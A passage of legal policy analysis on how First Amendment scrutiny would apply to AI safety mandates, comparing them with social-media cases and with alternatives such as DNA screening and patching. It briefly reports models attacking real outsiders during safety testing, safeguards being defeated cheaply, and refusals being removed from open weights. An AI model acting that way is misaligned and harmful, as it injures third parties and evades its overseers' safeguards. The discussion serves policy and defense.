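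Roberts also wrote that it would be "odd" to consider measures that apply only at abortion clinics, as some on his list do, if such measures were presumptively unconstitutional. He was explaining why he took up content neutrality first, so the remark isn't a firm rule. But it could hurt a developer who attacks a neutral duty, such as testing every model above a computing threshold, by proposing that the state forbid only answers about nerve agents. Although that ban would cover less speech, it would be content-based, because it singles out speech by subject, and would itself face strict scrutiny.

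The Supreme Court read *McCullen* narrowly in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (January 2025), which upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American operation. The challengers proposed, as alternatives, disclosure requirements, limits on data sharing, a negotiated security agreement and the law's own general procedure for designating foreign-controlled apps. Without working through these one by one, the justices said the government has "latitude" in designing content-neutral rules, and that a law isn't invalid just because a judge thinks something milder would serve adequately. They distinguished *McCullen* as a case in which the state had ignored milder measures that other places had already used successfully.

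### Age checks for pornography

The Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) concerned H.B. 1181, a Texas law that requires a commercial website to check that visitors are adults if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. The site must use government identification or transaction records. Violations can cost $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if minors get access as a result. The trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, partly because Texas could have encouraged parents to install filters. The appeals court applied rational-basis review. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and sided with Texas by six votes to three.

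Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, began with the settled rule that states may keep minors from seeing material that is obscene for minors, even though adults have a right to see it. He reasoned that the power to set an age limit includes the ordinary means of enforcing it, such as asking for identification, which shops have long done. Even adults, he concluded, have no right to see this material without proving their age. On that view, the law directly regulates only access without proof of age, which is unprotected, and burdens adults only incidentally. Thomas compared it to the ban on destroying draft cards in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), which the Court upheld against a man who had burned his card in protest.

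Thomas also feared that strict scrutiny would endanger ID checks in shops, because laws almost never survive it. By his count, the Court had upheld a law under strict scrutiny in only one free-speech case, *Holder*, which concerned a ban on aiding terrorist groups. He left out *Williams-Yulee* because Ginsburg's deciding vote did not rest on strict scrutiny. If a state relies on that case, the developer will probably cite Thomas in response.

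The earlier pornography cases all supported strict scrutiny, and Thomas distinguished them as cases about bans. *Playboy* concerned a ban on sexual channels for most of the day. The law in *Reno* offered a defense to publishers who checked ages, but many of them had no workable way to check. In *Ashcroft*, age checks were again only a defense, so prosecutors could charge a publisher who had carried them out, whereas Texas has to prove that a site did not check. The government had also conceded in *Ashcroft* that strict scrutiny applied. Thomas added that the internet had changed since 1999, when the trial judge made the findings in that case and two in five American households had internet access. By 2024, 95 percent of teenagers had access to a smartphone.

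Filtering, the alternative that had defeated COPA, did not change the outcome this time. The challengers proposed that Texas encourage filters on children's devices, or make internet providers block adult sites unless a household opts in. Thomas was willing to assume that these would work as well as age checks or better, but the law still survived intermediate scrutiny, "regardless of whether some other approach might be superior". He did not ask Texas to show that filters would fail, and he cited *McCullen* only for its definition of strict scrutiny.

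Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, called COPA a "near-twin" of the Texas law. An adult who has to send identification to a pornography site may fear a leak and stay away, so in her view the law burdens protected speech directly and because of its content. She pointed out that the *Playboy* majority had expressly refused to treat burdens more gently than bans. She thought the Texas law might still have survived strict scrutiny, because the state might be able to prove that filters work much less well than age checks. If it could, a court would have asked only whether another equally effective age check would burden adults less. Under the majority's test, Texas did not have to settle whether its law allows face scans, which the challengers considered better for privacy.

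*McCullen* and *Paxton* are hard to reconcile on who must prove what. The size of the burden on speech may explain the difference. Roberts thought the buffer zones stifled one of the most protected kinds of speech, while Thomas thought the age check was modest and that adults had no right to avoid it. A developer will cite *McCullen* against a state relying on *Paxton*. The state's position is stronger unless the developer can point to a milder measure with a record of success elsewhere, and few such measures exist yet for frontier AI.

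*Paxton* may not help a state get intermediate scrutiny at all. Thomas conceded in a footnote that bans and burdens on fully protected speech face the same level of scrutiny. His reasoning depends on the material being unprotected for some of its audience. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) notes that obscenity is so far the only category in which the Court has allowed different lines for adults and minors. It also sets out a broader reading, under which any law aimed at unprotected speech gets intermediate scrutiny for its side effects on protected speech, even if the law is content-based on its face.

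### Speech that a state calls conduct

The next term, in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court made it harder for states to avoid strict scrutiny by labeling speech as conduct. Colorado forbids licensed counselors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who only talks with her clients, challenged the law as it applied to her. The lower courts treated her counseling as professional conduct and applied rational-basis review, but the Supreme Court reversed, 8–1. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that talk does not become conduct just because a state calls it a treatment. He also wrote that the law favored one viewpoint, since it let counselors support a client's gender transition but not help the client resist it.

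Gorsuch described two situations in which a law burdens speech only incidentally. The law may restrict speech, such as an offer to sell contraband, because the speech is closely tied to separate unlawful conduct. Or it may restrict expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to the message, as when a burn ban stops a protest. The test is whether the law regulates speech in the case before the court, even if it mostly regulates conduct in other cases.

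The majority did not compare Colorado's law with any alternative. It sent the case back to the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny and, according to SCOTUSblog, strongly hinted that the law would fail. NetChoice, a trade group for online platforms that often sues over state internet laws, treats the decision as the end of a "labeling game" in which states relabel speech as conduct.

That may overstate its effect on AI laws, most of which do not take sides between viewpoints. Kagan, joined by Sotomayor, wrote separately that a content-based but viewpoint-neutral law would raise a harder question. She would relax the test where there is no realistic possibility that the government is suppressing ideas. A rule against helping people make nerve gas would seem to qualify. But her concurrence had only two votes, and the majority repeated that content-based laws generally face strict scrutiny.

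### Where the AI duties would probably fall

If courts treat model output as speech, these decisions suggest the following levels of scrutiny. The table lists testing and mitigation separately because a duty to evaluate a model raises different problems from a duty to stop it giving certain answers.

| Duty | Likely level | Drafting that would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing information | *Zauderer* or intermediate | Requiring opinions on disputed risks |
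| Reporting incidents to an agency | Rational basis or intermediate | Penalizing the output as well as requiring a report |
| Testing models and securing weights | Rational basis or intermediate | Applying the duty only to models that discuss certain subjects |
| Blocking dangerous answers | Strict, unless the answers count as part of a crime | Covering lawful as well as criminal uses |
| Approval before release | Intermediate or strict, depending on the criteria | Letting officials refuse a model because of its answers |

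A law that requires a company to publish information is normally content-based, so it faces strict scrutiny unless it qualifies for a lower level under the commercial speech rules, *Zauderer* review and the *Central Hudson* test. A state has a better chance if it requires a company to report what tests it ran and what they found. Requiring the company to say how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe compels an opinion on a question that experts dispute. SB 53 falls in between, because the risk-assessment summaries it requires may involve some judgment of that kind.

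Incident reporting requirements are easier to defend because the reports go to an agency and mostly concern events such as a death. The California and New York laws also cover cases where a model deceives its developer, and an official would have to read the model's output to know whether that had happened. That comes close to one of Roberts's signs of a content-based law. But the developer only has to report the facts, and the reporting requirement doesn't restrict what the model can output.

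Courts have not settled whether intermediate scrutiny applies at all to testing and security requirements. The Congressional Research Service found that appeals courts disagree about how to review laws that regulate conduct and incidentally burden speech. The Eighth Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny to a ban on gender transition procedures for minors that also barred referrals. On the same day, a Sixth Circuit panel applied rational-basis review to a licensing law for online auctioneers. A computing threshold is probably content-neutral. A revenue threshold singles out certain companies, but under *Turner* that triggers strict scrutiny only if the choice of speakers reflects a content preference.

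Duties to block answers are the most vulnerable to constitutional challenge. If a model explains how to culture a pathogen, the harm comes from what a reader does with the explanation, so the state's reason for the rule depends on the content. When a model carries out a cyberattack by itself or escapes its developer's control, the damage doesn't depend on anyone reading its output. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers both kinds of harm. If a legislature addressed them in separate, severable sections, a court could strike down the section on the first kind and leave the other in force.

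When harm occurs only if a reader acts on an answer, the state's best argument is probably the link to crime that Gorsuch described in *Chiles*. A rule against knowingly helping a misuser build a weapon fits that argument well. But a rule that blocks the same answer for everyone also stops students and vaccine researchers, who are committing no crime. The state could instead require developers to check who is asking and answer only qualified people, which would make the rule more closely resemble the Texas age check. But Thomas relied on a long tradition of asking young people for identification, and no comparable tradition exists for readers of microbiology.

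How a court treats pre-deployment approval depends mostly on what officials may consider. If they ask whether a company has finished its tests and protected its weights, a court could treat the requirement as a neutral rule about conduct, though the developer would still call it a prior restraint. Gorsuch wrote that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with a professional's qualifications, and approval based on testing and security stays fairly close to that tradition. The power senators were discussing in September to stop the release of unsafe models could go much further. If "unsafe" covers what a model will tell its users, the government should expect strict scrutiny and would need evidence that nothing less restrictive would work.

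## Alternatives that courts have named in social media cases

Many recent rulings on less restrictive alternatives come from lawsuits over children's use of social media. The trade groups NetChoice and CCIA have challenged state laws that make platforms check ages, get parents' consent or change what minors see. In *NetChoice v. Murrill* (2025), a federal judge in the Middle District of Louisiana counted nine other federal trial courts that had considered similar laws in the previous two years, eight of which had blocked a law at least in part. Appeals courts have since undone several of those rulings, so the cases are better evidence of which alternatives trial judges accept than of which ones ultimately defeat a law.

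### Parental controls, school rules and public education

Louisiana's Act 456 required social platforms with at least five million account holders worldwide to verify ages, get a parent's consent before giving a minor an account, and stop adults from messaging minors they weren't connected to. It also barred the platforms from targeting advertisements at minors using personal information other than age and location. Because the act exempted sites devoted mainly to news, sports, shopping, games and other listed purposes, the judge considered it content-based and applied strict scrutiny.

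The judge said that, instead of requiring age checks and parental consent, Louisiana could encourage parents to use the controls that platforms and devices already offered. Both sides agreed that such controls existed. The judge relied on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because parents could already control which games their children played. The judge's alternative to the advertising rule was to let minors opt out of targeted advertisements.

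The judge called the act "seemingly largely redundant" of parental controls. Unlike the COPA commission, which scored effectiveness, the judge did not estimate how often the controls work or how much the act would add. Under strict scrutiny, that gap in the evidence counts against the state.

Louisiana also could not rely on the fact that few parents use the tools. The judge quoted a Florida trial ruling that low use might mean parents don't know about the tools, can't work them or don't share the state's worries. The Florida judge thought the state should respond to any of these problems with a public education campaign. The Supreme Court reasoned in much the same way in *Playboy* about the tiny number of requests for cable blocking. This reasoning makes such a law hard to defend, because the state can be told to advertise tools that few parents use, and high use would make the law look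 unnecessary. The state would need evidence that parents who know about the tools and want to use them still can't protect their children.

The judge thought the act would also fail intermediate scrutiny, because it restricted so much harmless speech and missed so much of the harm. A 13-year-old would need a parent's consent to ask for homework help on a Reddit mathematics forum, but not to see harmful posts on a platform with fewer than five million account holders, which the act did not cover.

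Virginia lost in *NetChoice v. Jones* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, even though its evidence of harm was stronger than Louisiana's. Its law, SB 854, limited children under 16 to one hour a day on each platform unless a parent changed the limit. The state submitted a pediatrician's declaration that infinite scrolling, notifications and "likes" can be addictive, and NetChoice did not dispute its accuracy. The judge in the Louisiana case had criticized that state's expert for including only studies that showed correlation.

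According to the law firm DLA Piper, Judge Patricia Giles accepted that Virginia had a compelling interest but named three less restrictive alternatives: the platforms' own parental controls, limits on smartphones in schools, and public education about existing safeguards. She also objected to restricting minors first and leaving parents to lift what she called "a government-imposed default limit" (MediaPost, *Judge Blocks Virginia Time Limits For Social Media*). Nuechterlein (2026) reported that Virginia's attorney general promised to appeal.

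### Several partial measures together

None of Giles's three alternatives would do everything a daily limit does. A school rule doesn't affect a child's phone use at midnight, and parental controls protect only children whose parents turn them on. But a legislature can adopt several measures at once, so it makes sense to compare the law with the alternatives combined. Chief Justice Roberts took a similar approach in *McCullen*, where obstruction laws, injunctions and dispersal orders each addressed a different part of the problem outside clinics.

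A combination of measures is harder for the state to rebut than a single measure. Suppose that three measures each prevent 30 percent of a harm. If their failures are independent, about 34 percent of the harm gets past all three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so together they prevent about 66 percent. If they all fail for the same children, such as those whose parents pay little attention, they prevent only 30 percent. A state that shows only that each measure is weak has not ruled out that the three together would prevent most of the harm, so it also needs evidence about which children all three would fail to protect.

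Because burdens also add up, three mild restrictions could together limit more speech than the law they are supposed to replace, and then they would not be a less restrictive alternative. This was not a problem in Virginia, because school phone rules restrict speech only during part of the day and the other two measures leave the choice to families.

### One California law under both tests

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, SB 976, shows how much the level of scrutiny affects the result. Without a parent's consent, platforms could not show minors how many likes a post had received, and minors' accounts had to be private by default, with posts visible only to people connected to them. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reviewed both rules in one opinion in September 2025.

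In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Ryan Nelson wrote that the rule on like counts was content-based because it banned a particular piece of information. It failed strict scrutiny because California could encourage websites to offer voluntary filters for like counts, or teach children and parents about them. An appeals court would normally send this question back to the trial judge, but Nelson thought a 2024 Ninth Circuit ruling on a different California law had already settled it, so he discussed the alternatives in a few sentences. He cited no evidence that platforms would offer such filters or that families would use them.

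The private-account rule depended on who was connected to whom, regardless of what they posted, so the court applied intermediate scrutiny and left the rule in force. NetChoice could just as easily have said that California should teach parents to make accounts private, but Nelson did not ask whether that would work. He wrote that the rule reasonably fit the state's goal and that California had taken "a relatively nuanced approach".

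Courts also enjoined Arkansas's Act 900 in April 2026 and parts of Nebraska's act in June. The Nebraska judge let the state enforce a requirement that platforms give parents tools to monitor minors' messages, and NetChoice appealed, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice Wants Court To Block Nebraska Minor-Monitoring Law* (2026). Challengers usually propose parental tools as the less restrictive alternative, but requiring those tools creates a new burden, and a challenger can then look for a milder option. Similarly, an AI developer could propose voluntary testing in one case and oppose a testing mandate in the next without contradicting itself.

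### Rulings for the states

In June 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit restored Ohio's law requiring parental consent for children under 16 to use social media, ABC News' *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids’ use of social media restored* (2026) reported. The trial judge had compared the law to banning children from a library unless they brought a permission slip. The Sixth Circuit thought strict scrutiny applied because officials had to look at a site's content to decide whether children were likely to visit it, but the state still won, according to the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026). NetChoice called the decision "egregiously wrong" and asked the court to reconsider, MediaPost's *NetChoice Seeks New Hearing On Ohio Social Media Law* (2026) reported in July.

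Florida won on different grounds. Its 2024 law, HB 3, restricts minors' accounts on platforms with certain addictive features. In November 2025, in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit let the law take effect during the appeal. In an opinion by Judge Elizabeth Branch (2025), the majority considered the law content-neutral because it defined platforms by "a form of expression, not a subject matter", so only intermediate scrutiny applied. The court reversed the trial judge's injunction in October 2026, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*. The Louisiana judge had quoted that trial ruling on low use of parental controls. *Playboy* still supports the point, but a state can now answer that the best-known recent statement of it comes from a decision reversed on appeal.

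The tally of eight successful challenges therefore looks weaker than it did in December 2025. The Ohio and Florida injunctions are no longer in effect, and Georgia's ended in October 2026. The Fifth Circuit had already suspended Mississippi's while it considered the appeal. When the Supreme Court declined to intervene, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that NetChoice would probably win eventually but had not shown that the balance of harms favored it at that point.

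### Cases that ended before the comparison

Georgia won because NetChoice had wrongly brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a law as a whole, so the judges never had to consider alternatives. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that courts hearing such a challenge must first work out everything the law covers, then ask whether its unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its constitutional ones. That can take a lot of evidence, because even a single company's services could need separate treatment. The Court thought Facebook's curated News Feed might be expressive while its direct messages might not be.

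In the Georgia case, NetChoice named some of the members that the state's age-check law covered, including Reddit and YouTube, but did not list them all. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge* (2026) quotes Judge Kevin Newsom as writing that the court could not do the weighing *Moody* requires. His court had learned this lesson "the hard way", since the Supreme Court had overturned the Eleventh Circuit's ruling in *Moody*. The Florida half of *Moody* is still unfinished. In June 2026, five years after first blocking the law, the trial judge refused to decide the case for either side without a trial, according to Masnick and Gellis's *facial challenge*, a collection of Techdirt posts.

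The Ninth Circuit stopped short for similar reasons in the SB 976 case, where NetChoice also challenged limits on feeds that use a minor's data to choose posts. Nelson thought a feed carrying out a company's editorial choices would probably be protected speech, while one that only responded to users' behavior probably would not. The answer therefore depended on how each member's algorithm worked. NetChoice had more than 100 members, but it named six platforms it thought the law covered and described how three of them operated. As a result, it could not sue over the feeds on its members' behalf, and its facial challenge also failed for lack of evidence. The feed limits survived another attempt to block them in August 2026.

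In March 2026, the Ninth Circuit also ruled on California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a separate law for services that children are likely to use. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the judges thought the law's definition of those services might be content-based in some applications and content-neutral in others. They did not have enough information to strike it down on its face.

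A challenger can also sue too early. California's SB 976 requires platforms to determine users' ages starting in January 2027, but the state had not yet written the rules for doing so when the Ninth Circuit considered the challenge. The court said it could not judge the burden without those rules.

Texas's HB 18 requires platforms to filter several kinds of content for minors, including posts that promote suicide, eating disorders or drug abuse. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the filtering rule. On July 24, 2026, Judge Dana Douglas (2026), in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, upheld that part of the order for a different reason. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law, bars states from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. The Fifth Circuit concluded that enforcing the filtering rule would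 do this, so Section 230 overrode the rule and the court did not reach the First Amendment.

A second group of challengers in the Texas case included students, an advertising agency and a man who posts about living with bipolar disorder. They feared that platforms would remove useful posts along with harmful ones. The court held that they could not challenge the filtering and advertising rules, because the law regulated platforms and the challengers had not shown that any platform was likely to suppress their posts in response. A YouTube executive had said only that the company "may need" to filter too much. *Paxton* had meanwhile rejected the challenge to age checks on pornography sites.

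Judge James Ho, dissenting in part, would have let Texas enforce the filtering rule. He argued that a platform's choice of what to show is its own speech, so Section 230 does not protect it from liability for that choice. Neither opinion says whether filters controlled by parents would have worked as well as the Texas rule.

The table shows which alternatives judges named and which rulings ended before judges compared any.

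| Case | Court and date | Law | Level of scrutiny | Alternatives named | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NetChoice v. Bonta* | Ninth Circuit, September 2025 | California SB 976: hiding like counts | Strict | Voluntary filters; teaching children and parents | Rule blocked |
| Same | Same | Private accounts by default | Intermediate | None | Rule stands |
| Same | Same | Limits on personalized feeds | Not decided | None | Rule stands |
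| *NetChoice v. Murrill* | Louisiana trial court, December 2025 | Act 456: age checks and parental consent | Strict; also fails intermediate | Encouraging use of existing parental tools | Permanently blocked for ten companies |
| Same | Same | Limits on targeted advertising | Strict; also fails intermediate | Letting minors opt out | Same |
| *NetChoice v. Jones* | Virginia trial court, February 2026 | SB 854: one hour a day | Strict | Parental controls; school phone limits; public education | Preliminary injunction |
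| *CCIA v. Paxton* | Fifth Circuit, July 2026 | Texas HB 18: filtering content for minors | Not decided | None | Blocked under Section 230 |
| *NetChoice v. Attorney General* | Eleventh Circuit, October 2026 | Georgia SB 351: age checks and parental consent | Not decided | None | Facial challenge fails |

### What carries over to AI developers

The alternatives in these cases mostly depend on parents, who want to protect the child and often control the device. An AI safety mandate aims to prevent severe harm to people who may never have used the model, and no one comparable to a parent is in a position to prevent that harm. Teaching the public about existing safeguards would do little to stop someone deliberately trying to get around them.

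The Ninth Circuit's suggestion about like counts is easier to apply to AI because it relied partly on companies. California could encourage websites to offer filters, and a state could likewise encourage developers to test their models and adopt safeguards. A parent who leaves the controls off may have made a reasonable decision for the family, but a developer that skips a test exposes other people to the risk, so a state could fairly count each skipped test as a failure of the voluntary approach. California's finding that developers reported inconsistently would be initial evidence of such failure.

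Combinations of alternatives can also be proposed in challenges to frontier AI laws. A developer could propose prosecution together with liability, voluntary commitments and export controls, without having to claim that prosecution alone would prevent an attack. The state would then have to show which dangerous cases all of these measures miss. Measures that work in the same way tend to miss the same cases. For example, prosecuting misusers and suing them both depend on deterrence, so both fail against someone who expects never to be caught.

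Gaps in a law's coverage could also count against it in court. Louisiana's cutoff of five million account holders left the same posts available on smaller platforms. The revenue thresholds in the American frontier AI laws leave a similar gap, since a company with less revenue could release an equally dangerous model. A state can defend a computing threshold by showing that dangerous capabilities appear first in models trained with the most computing power. A revenue threshold is harder to defend on safety grounds, though the state could say that smaller companies cannot afford to meet the same duties. Exempting models by subject, such as those used for education or entertainment, would be even riskier, because exemptions of that kind led the Louisiana and Virginia judges to apply strict scrutiny.

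A developer would probably face lower procedural obstacles than NetChoice did. Few companies train frontier models, so a court could examine the full range of a mandate's applications more easily than it could for most of the internet. A developer could also avoid that inquiry, which *Moody* required, by suing over its own models alone. A trade group might still need its members to take part if its claim depended on how each model produces its answers, as NetChoice did for its claim about feeds. Researchers who fear losing useful answers would face the same difficulty as the Texas students, since they would have to show that the law was likely to make a developer withhold those answers.

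Timing could matter more, because if a legislature requires approval before release but leaves the criteria to an agency, a court may refuse to hear a challenge until the agency has written them. Section 230 probably offers developers less help than it gave the platforms in Texas, because it covers information that someone else provided and a model generates its own answers. A judge would therefore be more likely to reach the First Amendment question and have to compare the mandate with its alternatives.

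## User-side filtering and harms to people outside the conversation

Filters in *Ashcroft* and blocking on request in *Playboy* were good alternatives because parents controlled what came into the home. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Ashcroft* that COPA presumed parents lacked "the ability, not the will" to monitor what their children saw, and a filter gives them the ability. But someone who asks an AI model for help making a pathogen or breaking into a hospital's network has no reason to block the answer, and the people an attack would injure can't block what the model tells someone else.

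### Unwilling listeners

The idea that people should shield themselves from speech they dislike is older than the internet. A Los Angeles court sentenced Paul Cohen to 30 days in jail for wearing a jacket with a vulgar anti-draft slogan in a courthouse corridor. California argued that he had forced the slogan on unwilling viewers. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote for the Supreme Court majority that those viewers could protect themselves "simply by averting their eyes".

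The U.S. Supreme Court's *Erznoznik v. City of Jacksonville* (1975) applied the same reasoning to drive-in movies. Jacksonville had made it an offense to show nudity on a screen visible from a public street. The Court struck the ordinance down because passersby could look away. It recognized exceptions for speech that intrudes on the home and for captive audiences, such as bus passengers.

At oral argument, the city added that nudity on the screen distracted drivers and made accidents more likely. This was a claim about harm to third parties, since a distracted driver can hit someone who never saw the film. The justices objected that the ordinance singled out nudity when many other scenes would be just as distracting. They did not reply that drivers could look away, but suggested that a neutral traffic rule requiring theaters to shield their screens from the road might be reasonable.

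The law can help people keep speech out of their homes. Under the federal law challenged in *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), people who received advertisements they considered sexually provocative could have the Post Office order the sender to stop mailing them anything. Mail-order companies sued, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law, holding that a mailer's right to communicate "must stop at the mailbox of an unreceptive addressee". The householder's decision was final, even about a dry goods catalog, so no official had to judge the content. The order did not stop the sender from mailing other people.

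In all these settings, the person the speech might harm, or that person's parent, can block it. The victim of an AI-assisted attack cannot block the model's output, and some AI harms do not involve a reader at all. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked real people and organizations during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute.

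A state should therefore be able to prove easily that a filter controlled by the misuser would work less well than a safety mandate. A developer would need to propose a measure that depends on someone other than the misuser. Four such measures are similar enough to filtering to be worth testing.

| Measure | Who must act | Does it work for openly released weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Filters run by the developer | The developer | Mostly not, because users can run the model without them |
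| Filters set by users or employers | Whoever controls the account or device | Only on devices the employer controls |
| Screening of DNA orders | DNA suppliers and makers of synthesis machines | Yes |
| Software patching | Software makers and everyone who runs the software | Yes |

### Filters run by developers

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run separate classifiers that check requests and answers. A mandate to mitigate risks would require these safeguards, so a developer can't offer them as a substitute for the mandate and can only argue that companies already use them voluntarily.

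Some companies do this much better than others. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get four leading models to assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no general method of defeating the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than about $14,000. Defeating those on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. Since an attacker can choose the least protected model, the strong safeguards on the first two do little for the public if the others are equally capable. FAR.AI also proposes a minimum standard consisting only of defenses that developers already use, which would help a state show that a mandate is feasible.

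Safeguards have improved quickly. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2025 that the expert time needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. However, it still found ways around the safeguards in every system it tested.

Testing before release can also catch failures. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the biosecurity group asked versions of OpenAI's model for help evading the checks on DNA orders. An early version with the separate classifiers turned off rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every time. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public was probably never exposed to the flaw, but the model's own refusals had been missing as a second layer of protection.

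Filters also block harmless answers, which matters for the burden on speech. SecureBio's separate BioTIER test uses 542 biology prompts, both hazardous and benign. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 percent to 57 percent in early November 2026. A developer could use even the higher figure to argue that a duty to block dangerous answers would deny students and researchers a great deal of lawful information. The state could reply that the developer chose such a broad filter itself, and that the improvement shows a narrower one is possible.

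Most of these safeguards offer little protection once a developer releases the weights, because users can run the model without the classifiers and train it further to remove its refusals. One possible remedy is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, AISI found that this worked well and selectively for open protein models, but that further training could undo it.

### Filters set by users and employers

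A company or university can restrict and log what its staff ask an AI model. These controls might stop a careless employee, or a malicious one who needs the employer's account, but they would not stop someone who opens a personal account or downloads an open model at home.

User controls are more promising when a model acts on its own. Someone who asks an AI agent to tidy up a database doesn't want it to break into another company's server. Like the parents in *Ashcroft*, this user wants to prevent harm and may just need the means to do it. A developer could reasonably propose better controls for such users in place of some testing duties. But a state could respond that user controls are not enough, since models attacked outsiders even while specialists at AISI were testing them.

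### Screening DNA orders

DNA synthesis companies make genetic material to order, mostly for ordinary researchers. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with known dangerous ones and check who the customer is. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), calls synthetic DNA the best place to interrupt an attempt to engineer a pandemic pathogen, because almost every method needs it.

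Screening is a strong candidate for a less restrictive alternative because it burdens hardly any speech. It restricts the sale of a physical product and leaves people free to ask a model whatever they like. It also has industry support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter calling for mandatory screening, signed by the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. In court, a developer could cite the letter as proof that it takes the danger seriously and has offered a better remedy.

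The weakness of screening is that it works only if enough suppliers do it. Staff at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, who also wrote the guide, worked with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande to model a malicious buyer who may give up, get caught, find a supplier that doesn't screen, or try again. In their model, screening achieved little until 50 to 60 percent of suppliers did it. IFP recommends a target of more than 80 percent by 2030. About 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA, with 25 percent in the United States, 33 percent in China and 11 percent in the European Union. An American law that covered every domestic supplier would therefore leave coverage well below 50 percent unless many foreign suppliers also screened.

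Many suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids screen orders, some voluntarily and others because they want American customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American purchasing rules could give suppliers abroad an economic incentive to screen. Still, IFP concludes that two decades of voluntary effort have not produced enough coverage, and that unpublished tests confirm screening is inadequate across the industry.

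The federal government adopted a stricter policy on November 5, 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and synthesis machines from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use a government-verified screening system, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, although bills in both houses of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to them.

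Even full coverage would leave other routes open. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science*'s reporting. She notes that the policy leaves out machines already in use and that scientists can alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch.

AI may also make screening less reliable. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that systems that look for similarity to known threats may miss a redesigned sequence with the same function. IFP considers this problem less urgent than coverage. IFP describes a study in which AI design tools from around 2023 produced sequences that evaded screening, but the screening companies have since updated their software. A few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way did not reliably keep working in laboratory tests.

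If a state, rather than Congress, had passed the mandate, it could also argue that a measure is not an available alternative when only another government can make it work, and a court might agree. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes a California bill, AB 1864, that sought to require screening within the state, but warns that buyers could easily get around a patchwork of state rules. In *Ashcroft*, Congress could have promoted filters across the country, but California has no such power over suppliers in China.

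### Patching by potential victims

The corresponding defense against cyberattacks is for software makers to fix flaws and for everyone else to install the fixes. This again places almost no burden on speech, and attackers can't exploit a patched flaw, whether or not they use AI.

Patching takes time, however, and depends on millions of organizations. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that the WannaCry worm exploited two months later. The worm still spread widely, including through British hospitals, because many computers lacked the fix. A hospital patient has even less control than a parent with a filter, since the patient can't update the hospital's software.

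AI could give defenders less time to find and fix flaws. On cyber tasks, AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. That lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A mandate that keeps a closed model from helping intruders may therefore give defenders only a few months before an open model can do similar work. A developer would say this is too short to justify the burden, and that defenders have to rely mostly on patching anyway. A state would answer that defenders can use those months to patch.

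### The argument for defending at the point of harm

A developer's best argument is that DNA screening and patching work regardless of where the attacker got help. Courts preferred filters to COPA partly because filters also blocked foreign websites, which the law did not reach. A mandate on American developers likewise does not reach many foreign models, or attackers who rely on textbooks or their own training.

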